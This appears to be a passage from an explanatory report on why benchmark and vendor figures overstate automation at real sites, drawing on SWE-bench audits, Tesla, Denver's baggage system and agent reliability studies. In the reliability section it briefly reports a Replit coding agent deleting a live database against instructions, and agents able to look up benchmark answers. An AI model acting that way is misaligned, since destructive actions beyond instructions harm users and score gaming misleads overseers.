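A similar substitution occurs in benchmarks for AI agents that write software. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and an automated grader tests the result. In a real project, a maintainer (a developer responsible for the software) would also read the change and decide whether to merge it into the official version.

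In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of the grader with human review. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. They would have refused to merge about half of the changes that passed the tests.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that as the best achievable result and divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On average, the agents' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below their benchmark scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it.

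Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the problem or broke other parts of the software. Somebody who needs a script for one afternoon may not care about untidy code, but a maintainer has to work with it for years. A change that does not fix the problem is a failure for both, even if it passes the tests.

METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the grader's results and eight minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The exact times are uncertain because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable.

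The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise the work after comments from the maintainer. METR therefore does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. But it also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the agents' changes easier to accept.

METR also tested older models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and much of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. Maintainers may reject a considerably smaller share of current agents' passing changes, so a buyer can't assume that METR's figure of one half still holds.

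### When the tests are wrong

A faulty test can also reject good code and make an agent's score too low. METR checked for this by asking maintainers to review a small set of changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the grader. The grader had rejected valid work on only one problem. However, METR had not chosen the set at random, and a larger audit of another benchmark found far more faults.

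That benchmark was SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, in which it had found design faults and contamination, which usually means that models saw the tasks or their solutions during training. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. An AI-assisted review identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers identified 249.

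Many of the faults can make an agent fail even when it has done everything it was asked to do. Some tests require details of the code that are not in the instructions, and some instructions leave out a requirement or point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check only part of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers found this last problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%.

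Leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so the model that reached 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed requirements that the instructions left out, or submitted incomplete work that weak tests accepted. A buyer can't tell from the score alone which of these happened, so even one who knows that 30% of the tasks are broken doesn't know whether to adjust the score up or down.

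## When the site's work varies more than the test did

A test that measures the right result and marks every answer correctly can still mislead a buyer if its cases are more uniform than the work at the site. A system usually does much worse on exceptions than on the routine cases it was designed for, so its overall success depends heavily on how common exceptions are.

Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of routine cases and 40% of exceptions. Exceptions make up 5% of the vendor's test cases and 30% of the cases at the buyer's site.

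| Out of 1,000 cases | Vendor's test | Buyer's site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exceptions | 50 | 300 |
| Failures on routine cases | 95 | 70 |
| Failures on exceptions | 30 | 180 |
| Overall success | 87.5% | 75% |

The system is the same in both places, yet it fails twice as often at the site. Exceptions cause about a quarter of the failures in the test and almost three-quarters of them at the site. The general formula is:

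overall success = routine success − share of exceptions × (routine success − success on exceptions)

The difference in brackets is 50 percentage points here, so every extra ten points of exceptions lowers overall success by five.

A developer who tunes the system to this test will probably work on the wrong cases. Raising routine success from 90% to 95% adds almost five points to the test score and 3.5 points at the site. Raising success on exceptions from 40% to 60% adds only one point to the test score but six at the site.

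The test also provides very little information about exceptions. In a test of 100 cases, only five are exceptions, and two successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. Even a buyer who knew that 30% of the site's cases were exceptions, and who fully trusted the test's success rate on routine cases, could only predict that the overall success rate would fall between about 65% and 89%.

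### Tesla's assembly line

Tesla ran into this problem when it tried to automate the final assembly of its Model 3 sedan. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, initially promised as many as 200,000 of the cars by the end of 2017 and planned to build them with an unprecedented number of robots. According to BloombergQuint's *Hell for Elon Musk Is a Midsize Sedan*, Tesla finished the year with just under 2,700.

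Most carmakers already used machines to stamp, weld and paint car bodies. These jobs suit machines because each body is rigid and arrives in the same place. In final assembly, workers fit seats, wiring, carpets and trim into the painted body, and many of these parts bend or shift. Business Insider's *The robots are killing Tesla* quotes analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, who said that Tesla had tried to automate this stage too, along with putting parts in the right order for the line. Tesla (2018) told investors in May that machines were installing the instrument panel, seats and wheels, and joining the battery pack and drive unit to the body.

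Gizmodo Australia reported that the robots at Tesla's seat station were slow and inconsistent at tightening bolts and connecting wires. Tesla changed the station so that robots moved the seats into place and workers tightened the bolts and connected the wires. The company also scrapped a "crazy complex network of conveyor belts" that Musk said was not working, according to *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (Korosec, 2018).

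StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2018 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2018) transcribes a call in which Musk told investors about a robot that had to pick up fibreglass mats and bond them to the top of the battery pack. The "fluffer bot", as he called it, had a vision system, but it often failed to pick up a mat or dropped it in a random place, and the line kept stopping. Tesla then tested cars with and without the mats and found no difference in cabin noise, so it hadn't needed the robot.

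InsideEVs' *Check Out This Amazing Look Inside The Tesla Fremont Factory* later quoted a writer on Tesla's lesson that machines are good with parts that are always the same size and in the same place, while people are better with fabrics, belts and wires. The writer listed bolts among the parts that suit machines, although machines had failed with the seat bolts. The likely reason is tolerance, the small variation that engineers allow in the size and position of parts. The bolts are nearly identical, but the position of the hole varies slightly with the seat and the car body. A worker corrects for that by feel, but a robot needs sensors and software.

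Tesla's Model 3 output remained below target for months. In a week at the end of March 2018, the company made 2,020 cars against a target of 2,500. It came extremely close to its next target, 5,000 a week by the end of June, according to *The Agility, Persistence, and Pain Behind Tesla’s Model 3 Manufacturing Turnaround* (Morris, 2018). It made about 5,000 in each of several weeks in July. But Tesla (2018) told investors that it averaged roughly 4,300 a week over the third quarter, even excluding planned shutdowns.

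Final assembly caused only part of the delay. For months the main bottleneck was the line that made battery modules, and Musk also blamed the amount of new technology in the car. The recovery had several causes too. Some line workers put in 10- or 12-hour days, up to six days a week, and Tesla added another assembly line in a tent outside the factory.

The tent allows a rough comparison between more and less automation. Tesla had designed its main indoor line around hundreds of robotic lifters that brought parts to the cars. In August, Tesla (2018) explained that the line's density and the lifters' frequent downtime had made it much harder than expected to increase production. The tent line had a simpler layout, like that of the line Tesla used for its older models. Tesla said the two lines were roughly equal in quality and production cost, so the more elaborate one had no clear advantage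 at that point. Fortune (2018) reported that Musk went further and called the tent line "way better". Dave Sullivan, an analyst and former Ford factory supervisor, replied that if so, either somebody had made really bad decisions about the indoor line or Tesla had other problems still to discover.

Automation did work in much of the factory. Stamping, welding, painting and battery pack assembly remained highly automated, and Morris reports that some Model 3 processes needed far fewer workers than the same processes on older models.

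General Motors and Volkswagen had already made the same mistake when they tried and failed to automate final assembly, according to Gardner Business Media's *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation*. The article quotes Bernstein's advice to stabilise a process before automating it, because a company that automates first gets "automated errors". Running the process by hand for a while also lets engineers see which exceptions occur and how workers deal with them.

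### Google's eye-disease model in Thailand

Tesla's machines attempted the awkward cases and failed. Google's model for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected many of its awkward cases, which was safer but left nurses and patients to deal with the consequences.

The disease, diabetic retinopathy, damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take ten weeks. Google's model could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

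Researchers had already tested such a model on Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compares the model with human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. All of the images were gradable, so the test had no photographs too dark or blurred for a diagnosis.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the model at 11 clinics. The nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images.

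Patients whose images the model rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when the model rejected a photograph in which they saw no sign of disease, and they sometimes retook or edited it. Slow internet connections added to the delays because the system had to upload every image. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a day, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

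The researchers changed the procedure in response. Lead researcher Beede explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside the patient's medical records, so that patients travelled only if they needed to.

Beede and colleagues studied how the model fitted into the nurses' work and did not set out to measure its accuracy. Their findings explain why it caused trouble but can't show whether patients were better or worse off overall. Some nurses benefited a great deal. Beede told MIT Technology Review about one who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the new tool.

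A separate study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), measured the model's accuracy during the fieldwork, in 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The model gave its results on the spot, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. For vision-threatening disease, the model's accuracy was 94.7% and the specialists' was 93.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model found 91.4% of the patients with such disease, while the specialists found 84.8%.

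These are strong results for clinics in normal use, but the accuracy figure leaves out images that the model could not grade, which count only towards the number of referrals. In the study, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred because of eye disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. The model could therefore match specialists on the images it graded and still cause unnecessary journeys for patients whose images it could not grade.

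In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) called the expected benefits, such as more patients attending follow-up appointments, "implied but unproven". They added that a referral does little good where no specialist is available to treat the patient.

Rejected images were still a problem after the system had screened more than 600,000 people in India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) had American ophthalmologists grade a random sample of 4,537 photographs. On gradable photographs, the model detected 97.0% of severe cases and cleared 96.4% of the rest. But it rejected 947 photographs (20.9% of the sample), while the ophthalmologists found only 596 (13.1% of the sample) ungradable. At least 351 of the photographs the model rejected were therefore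 good enough for an expert to read.

The Indian programme also referred patients whose photographs the model rejected. In the sample, the model rejected more photographs than the 674 in which it reported at least moderate retinopathy. It rejected 32.5% of photographs of people over 60, compared with 14.9% of those of younger people.

Brant and colleagues explain that the developers had set a strict standard for image quality to keep diagnoses accurate, and that a hospital could relax it. A looser standard would mean fewer needless referrals but probably more wrong diagnoses. A vendor can therefore raise its reported accuracy just by making the system reject more cases. A buyer should ask for both the accuracy and the rejection rate, measured at clinics with cameras, lighting and patients like its own.

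### Humanoid robots in factories

Makers of humanoid robots promote them partly as a way to handle varied work. A conventional robot needs a cell built around its job, while a humanoid could in theory walk to the next job. But most results from 2025 and 2026 are for one task at a time, and most come from the companies that make or use the robots.

In January 2026 Michael Tam, chief brand officer of the large Chinese robot maker UBTech, made an unusually modest claim for his company's own product. He said that the Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* also reports that a person had to change the robot's hand for different tasks. UBTech hopes to reach 80% of human performance by 2027. Even a robot working at 40%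 of a person's pace may be worth having, since it would do an eight-hour shift's work in 20 hours, provided that nobody had to watch it.

BMW has published figures from a longer trial at its Spartanburg plant in the United States, where a humanoid called Figure 02 picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. According to a BMW press release (Torka, *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*), the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours over ten months in 2025. That is about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. These figures can't be compared with UBTech's because the release doesn't give a worker's speed at the same job or how often somebody had to help the robot.

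The total of 1,250 hours is also surprisingly low for ten months. BMW describes ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, which would add up to 1,250 hours in 25 weeks, and ten months contain about 43. Either the robot was on the line for little more than half of the period, or it stood idle for much of each shift.

BMW found that the move from the laboratory to the factory went faster than expected. The choice of task probably helped. The robot handled rigid parts in a body shop that BMW chose because it was already highly automated, so the work probably varied little more than it had in the laboratory.

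By the summer of 2026, some Chinese companies were reporting better results. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a PIABOT Robotics robot that tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, a job that had taken a worker about 18. PIABOT also reported 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial at an electronics manufacturer. In June, Agibot ran eight robots around the clock for several days on a tablet computer production line. They sorted good products from defective ones with a 100% success rate, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). These results suggest that the new robots can match or beat a worker at a well-chosen station, although the PIABOT robot's average time may have been slower than 12.9 seconds.

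A robot can also have a high success rate and still be slow. Aitu, which develops sewing robots, told Xinhua that its robots successfully separated pieces of fabric 97% of the time when handling one product category and one type of fabric. A month earlier, the company's chief executive had put its humanoid robot's efficiency at 20% to 30% of a worker's, according to 潮新闻's report *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成* (2026). The reporter watched a prototype take ten seconds to move a piece of cloth to the table. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that humanoids still could not run a whole production process without people.

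Outside observers have been more sceptical than the makers, though they have mostly offered opinions rather than measurements. Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis told the Financial Times that many deployments were only demonstrations or proofs of concept. MERICS's *UBTech*, a commentary from a German institute that studies China, describes the company's partnerships with large technology firms as pilots and concept tests so far. *Les robots humanoïdes dans les usines automobiles ne seraient finalement pas si* (Loupia, August 2026) reported that several economists and robotics researchers doubted the promised gains at BMW, Hyundai and Tesla. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reached a similar conclusion that month.

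Tan Dapeng, a mechanical engineer at Zhejiang University of Technology, told 潮新闻 that humanoids still had to become more autonomous, more stable and better at handling exceptions. He gave the example of tightening a nut, where the robot first has to line up the threads. Some nuts are slightly out of specification, and an experienced mechanic adjusts their angle by hand before tightening them. A demonstration that used only nuts within specification would not show whether a robot could make that adjustment.

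### Messy tasks for AI agents

METR has studied a similar problem in AI agents, which it calls messiness. In its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR counted how many of 16 messiness features each of its software and research tasks had. These features, such as novel situations, limited resources and the need to coordinate in real time, tend to make real work harder than a test. The tasks had an average of 3.2 features and none had more than 8, whereas METR estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

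Agents did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each extra feature of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. At that rate, an agent that completed 80% of tasks with three of the features would complete about 56% of equally long tasks with six. The estimate may not hold for work like writing a research paper, because METR had no tasks that messy.

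METR also found that agents were improving about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so a buyer should not assume that each feature still lowers scores by eight points.

METR also compared different tasks, so the messier ones may have been harder for reasons the 16 features did not capture. A better experiment would give the same agents two versions of one task. In the tidy version, an agent might receive 20 invoices in the same format, with complete instructions. In the messy version, a few invoices would be crooked scans, two would contradict each other, and the agent would have to ask a colleague for a missing account number. Since the job would be the same, any consistent difference in success would come from the messiness.

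A company could run a simpler version on its own records by testing an agent separately on routine and awkward cases from the previous month. It would need a fair number of awkward cases, because even with 50 of them and a success rate of 40%, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way.

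## How small failure rates add up

Rare faults can cost a site as much output as frequent exceptions do, because many automated systems are chains in which every part has to work at once. The starting point is the availability of a single machine, the share of scheduled time in which it is able to run. It depends on two averages:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

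The time between failures includes only the time the station is running. A station that runs for 99 minutes on average and then takes one minute to repair has an availability of 99%. So does a station that runs for 99 hours and takes an hour to repair.

The buyer controls the repair time in this formula, since it depends on spare parts and on how quickly a technician arrives. A vendor that measures availability with its own engineer beside the machine is measuring its own repair time rather than the buyer's. If the one-minute repair takes five minutes at the buyer's site, the station's availability drops from 99% to 95%.

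### Fifty stations in a row

Consider a line of 50 stations, each 99% available, with no room for parts to wait between them. When one station stops, the stations before it have nowhere to put their parts and the stations after it have nothing to work on, so the whole line stops. If the stations fail independently, the chance that all 50 are working at a given moment is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times:

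0.99^50 = 0.605

The line delivers about 61% of its rated output.

This calculation lets a station break down while the line is standing still. That can happen to a computer, but a gripper doesn't wear out or drop a part while it is idle. Suppose instead that a stopped station cannot fail. While the line runs for 99 minutes, each of the 50 stations fails once on average, and each failure stops the line for one minute. The line therefore needs 149 minutes to do 99 minutes of work:

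line availability = 1 / (1 + number of stations × repair time / time between failures) = 99/149 = 66%

| Stations, each 99% available | Line, if failures are independent | Line, if stopped stations cannot fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 50 | 61% | 66% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% |

A real line usually has some faults of each kind. On either assumption, a 50-station line reaches 90% only if each station is available about 99.8% of the time, which means cutting every station's downtime by four-fifths. If repairs take five minutes instead of one, the 66% in the table falls to 28%.

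### What buffers recover and what they cost

Factories recover much of this output with buffers, places where parts can wait between stations. If a station stops, the stations after it work through the waiting parts, and those before it keep going until the buffer is full.

One buffer in the middle of the 50-station line would split it into two halves of 25 stations, each of which, by the second formula, could run 80% of the time on its own. If the buffer never ran empty or filled up, the line would deliver 80% of its rated output instead of 66%. Buffers like that between every two neighboring stations would raise the line to 99%, the availability of a single station. Real buffers sometimes run empty or fill up, so they recover only part of the difference.

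How large a buffer needs to be depends mainly on how long the stoppages last. Suppose a station handles one part a minute and is available 99% of the time. If its stoppages last a minute, a buffer of a few parts will cover most of them. If it runs for 99 hours between failures and then takes an hour to repair, it needs a buffer of 60 parts or more.

Buffers take up floor space and tie up money in unfinished parts. They also make each part take longer to finish. If a line makes one part a minute and has 600 parts waiting in its buffers, each part spends ten hours waiting. Faults take longer to find too. If a station starts drilling holes in the wrong place and the next inspection comes after a buffer, it may make 60 bad parts before anybody notices.

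### Denver's baggage system

In these formulas, a station affects the others only by stopping. But in the automated baggage system at Denver International Airport, one fault could cause another.

The farthest concourse at Denver's airport is about a mile from the terminal, and the planners wanted bags to get from check-in to the aircraft within 20 minutes. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, described the baggage system's design in *New Denver Airport* (1994). About 4,000 carts would run on 17 miles of track at up to 24 miles an hour, with 5,000 motors, 2,700 photocells and more than 150 computers.

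GAO's *Denver International Airport* (1995) describes how the city chose an airport-wide baggage system despite its consultants' warnings. In April 1990 one firm warned that the planned opening in October 1993 left too little time to design, install and test such a system. A second firm reached the same conclusion in August, and the city chose ordinary tugs and carts. In July 1991 the city changed its mind. The aviation director wanted one system for the whole airport, and baggage experts from United and American Airlines had assured him that it could be ready. In May 1992, after several airlines had questioned the plan, the city gave a $195.6 million contract to BAE Automated Systems, which was already designing a smaller system for United.

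According to Calleam Consulting's *Case Study* (2008), experts from Munich airport also warned Denver that their much simpler system had taken two years to build and had then run around the clock for six months before opening so that engineers could find the bugs. Denver's chief engineer was reportedly convinced by a large prototype that BAE had built in a warehouse. A prototype can show that a moving cart catches a bag, but it provides little evidence of how the system will work when thousands of carts compete for the same tracks.

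BAE ran the first large-scale test in February 1994, a month before the then-planned opening date, and the system failed badly. GAO described how one fault led to another. During a jam, the computers lost track of which carts were full. After the restart, conveyors loaded more bags into the full carts, and the bags fell onto the track and caused another jam. Elsewhere, carts bumped together near a loading point and arrived out of step with the conveyor, so bags dropped into the gap and got stuck under the carts. A calculation from each component's own failure rate would have missed these failures, because they happened only after something else had gone wrong.

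Empty carts caused a similar problem. According to Calleam Consulting, the system had more than 100 pickup points and had to send empty carts to each one before the bags arrived. *The Denver International Airport Automated Baggage Handling System* (Bainum, Ji and Kheny, 2005), a student project based largely on press and journal articles, describes over a hundred queues that fed into each other. A belt could unload an aircraft only if empty carts were waiting, and those carts first had to deliver their previous bags. A delay at one gate could therefore leave another short of carts.

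Queues like these get much worse as a system approaches its capacity. In the simplest model, where both arrivals and handling times vary at random, the average time a bag spends at one point is:

average time = handling time / (1 − share of capacity in use)

At 50% of capacity, a bag takes twice its handling time to get through the system. At 90% it takes ten times its handling time, and at 95% it takes twenty times. This model describes a single queue, but Denver had many queues that depended on each other.

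Before Denver's new airport opened, Richard de Neufville, an engineer at MIT, argued in *The baggage system at Denver* (1994) that new, complex systems rarely perform acceptably near capacity. He predicted that United would make the baggage system work by drastically reducing its complexity and performance.

In September 1994 the city of Denver, United Airlines and BAE, which built the airport's automated baggage system, agreed to simplify the control of the carts, send more of them to United's concourse and cut the rate of each line from 65 bags a minute to 30. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late. The automated system carried only United's outgoing and odd-sized baggage, and workers used tugs and carts to move bags for the other two concourses.

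The baggage system's cost rose from about $195 million to over $290 million. GAO estimated that the delay would cost the airport and the airlines about $360 million, including $230 million in operating deficits and $86 million for the replacement system and changes to the automated one. The two totals overlap, so they can't be added.

The delay had other causes besides interacting faults. GAO concluded that the project was too difficult for the time allowed. The city kept ordering changes, and BAE complained that it could not get into its work areas. In May 1993, five months before the original opening date, a city engineer noted that BAE had not started writing the software for a key system that would direct the carts.

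The next ten years are better evidence that the design itself was at fault, because there was no longer an opening date to meet. Even the simplified system broke down regularly, according to The New York Times' *Denver Airport Saw the Future. It Didn't Work* (2005). United claimed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Airport of Tomorrow Mired In Mile-High Controversy* that its rate of lost or damaged bags in Denver was at least as good as at other airports. But in 2005 the airline decided to switch the system off, expecting to save $1 million a month in maintenance. That summer it had tried using workers for transfer baggage, and mishandled bags fell sharply compared with the previous July. United was in bankruptcy at the time, so it also had a strong reason to cut costs.

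De Neufville advised airports to install backup systems from the start. If two systems are each available 90% of the time and fail independently, at least one is working 99% of the time. But a backup that needs people is expensive. United had 1,100 baggage workers at the old airport and told GAO that the manual system of tugs and carts would require another 600. GAO doubted that it would be much use as a backup if so many people had to stand by.

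### Sainsbury's automated depots

The British supermarket chain Sainsbury's built four fully automated depots in the early 2000s. They cost about £100 million each, compared with around £25 million for an ordinary depot, according to The Independent. The machinery kept breaking down, and one box of the wrong size could stop a whole depot.

A depot handles so many boxes that even a very small failure rate matters. Suppose a sorting line handles 1,000 boxes an hour, one box in 1,000 jams it, and a worker takes six minutes to clear the jam. The line runs for 60 minutes out of every 66, or 91% of the time. Now suppose ten of these lines share a conveyor, so that a jam on one stops them all. Each hour of running then brings ten jams, which take an hour to clear, so the lines run only half the time.

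The Grocer's *Was Sainsbury's automated fulfilment system flawed from the start* reported that two of the four depots, Hams Hall and Waltham Point, could not move fast-selling goods efficiently. Suppliers' delivery notices were also late or inaccurate. A Sainsbury's manager later admitted to The Grocer that the four depots turned away half of suppliers' deliveries at the worst point. The chief executive, Sir Peter Davis, had insisted on completing a seven-year programme in three years.

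In October 2004 Davis's successor, Justin King, announced a write-off of £260 million, with £140 million for computer systems and £120 million for the automated supply chain. He said the depots would never work as Davis had envisaged, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury's unveils £2.5bn rescue plan*. Sainsbury's decided to hire 3,000 more shop staff and reopen an old depot. It also wrote off stock worth £80 million according to The Independent, or about £30 million according to Tech Monitor. Much of it had rotted at the back of shops because managers did not know it was there, so they could not use it to cover late deliveries.

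Reports differ on how far Sainsbury's returned to manual work. Information Age's *Sainsburys dogged by supply chain problems* reported that all four of the newly automated depots would close, while Progressive Grocer's *Sainsbury's Dumps Inefficient Systems* said that only some would close and staff would manage stock levels by hand. Sainsbury's head of IT then denied, in Progressive Grocer's *Sainsbury's IT Chief Hits Back*, that the company had decommissioned any systems as a result of the review. Sainsbury's later announced that it had improved the reliability of its network and distribution systems by 90%. The company therefore probably returned to manual work only in part, and some of the trouble came from rushed or unfinished work that engineers could fix.

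### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Factory staff can observe a machine's stoppages over weeks of running. Benchmarks for AI agents usually allow only one attempt at each task, so a score of 90% doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same task on another attempt.

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for eight attempts:

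pass@8 = 1 − (1 − p)^8

pass^8 = p^8

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@8) is practically 100%, but the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 43%. Pass@8 is the relevant measure for a mathematician who needs one correct proof and can check it, while pass^8 is the relevant measure for a company whose agent answers the same refund question for eight customers.

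Attempts are seldom independent in this way, because some tasks are harder for the agent than others. An agent that has failed a task once is more likely than average to fail it again. The following three agents all have an average score of 90%:

| The agent's success on each task | Succeeds at the same task eight times in a row |
| --- | --- |
| 90% on every task | 43% |
| 100% on half of the tasks, 80% on the other half | 58% |
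| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% |

The 43% is the worst case. Any difference in difficulty between tasks raises the result for the same average score.

But each of the three agents has the same 43% chance of getting eight different tasks all right if the tasks are drawn at random. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of the work has the advantage that its employer can learn which tasks those are and give them to a person.

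### Reliability across fifteen models

The most thorough study of the subject so far is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, first posted in February 2026. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them with twelve metrics:

- consistency: whether repeated attempts produce the same outcome, by similar steps and at a similar cost;
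- robustness: whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently;
- predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety: how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that does.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues reported safety separately, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

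The final version of the study tested 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of research tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and the study used 165 of them. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers, and the study used only the 26 of 50 tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, with the model on its least random setting where the provider allowed that.

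Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of model releases, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeded 16.7% of the time and had a reliability score of 0.69, while the most reliable agent succeeded 74.6% of the time and scored 0.87. These raw scores make progress in reliability look slower than it was, because even an agent that usually fails gets more than two-thirds of the maximum score. Compared with the least accurate agent, the most reliable one had 70% fewer failures and a 58% smaller gap to a perfect reliability score. Reliability still lags behind the success rate, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

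Part of the compression comes from how the study scores consistent outcomes. For each task the score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the least accurate agent got 0.80 for consistent outcomes, almost as much as the most accurate agent's 0.85.

That 0.85 implies that the most accurate agent had mixed results on between 16% and 23% of tasks. Its accuracy was 80%, so if the tracker averaged both figures across tasks in the same way, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on between 61% and 75% of tasks. If the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, that figure would have been 33%. The agent was much more consistent than multiplying its accuracy across five attempts would predict, but a buyer who saw only the 80% score would still overestimate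 how many tasks it could do every time.

For the final version, Rabanser and colleagues added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest of the 15 models. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA, and the gains on τ-bench were again small. The researchers also corrected the formula for consistent outcomes and blocked several ways agents could have looked up GAIA's answers. The final version doesn't cover GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5, so the trend may have changed. The researchers also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another scaffold might have given different results.

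### Whether errors must defeat long tasks

The arithmetic of the 50-station line suggests that agents will rarely complete long tasks. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and any mistake ruins the result, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks and fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks.

By late 2026, however, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such a task can easily involve hundreds of steps. To finish half of all 500-step tasks, an agent can make a fatal mistake in only about one step in 700. Current agents probably make mistakes more often than that, but they notice many of them and put them right. The formula should therefore count only the mistakes that remain:

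chance of success = (1 − error rate × share of errors not repaired)^steps

If the agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs nine out of ten of them, 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired mistake. Its success rate is then 90% over 100 steps and 61% over 500. Repairing mistakes also takes time, much like stoppages on a production line. If a 500-step job has five mistakes and each takes 20 steps to find and fix, the job becomes 20% longer.

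Rabanser and colleagues provide some direct evidence that agents can recover from tool failures. They made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%, through errors such as failed logins. If each of ten tool calls in a task failed at that rate and the agent never retried, it would complete only 11% of such tasks. In the tracker's results, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy despite the injected failures.

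A failed login is easy to notice because the tool returns an error message. Faulty code also often crashes or fails a test, which warns the agent that something is wrong. Such checks make repeated attempts useful. An agent that succeeds half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, but a person or program has to recognise the correct result.

Agents have been much worse at judging their own work without such a check. In the same study, agents rated their confidence after finishing each task. The AUC, here the probability that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent was among those at 0.54, barely better than chance, so its ratings would have been little help in choosing which results to check again.

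Some mistakes can't be repaired even if the agent notices them. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live database against instructions. In their τ-bench runs, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, though most violations were not severe and the newest models broke rules much less often. If an agent issues a wrong refund at step 12, the customer already has it by step 13. For actions like these, the original error rate matters more than the rate after repairs.

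## The human work that remains, and the new work created

A company can prevent most wrong refunds by having an employee approve every refund before the agent sends it. The employee's time adds to the system's cost, but a vendor's figure for the share of work automated doesn't include that time.

Suppose an office worker handles 100 requests a day. Ninety are routine and take three minutes each, and ten are exceptions that take 15 minutes each, so the work takes seven hours. A vendor correctly says that its software can handle 90% of the requests.

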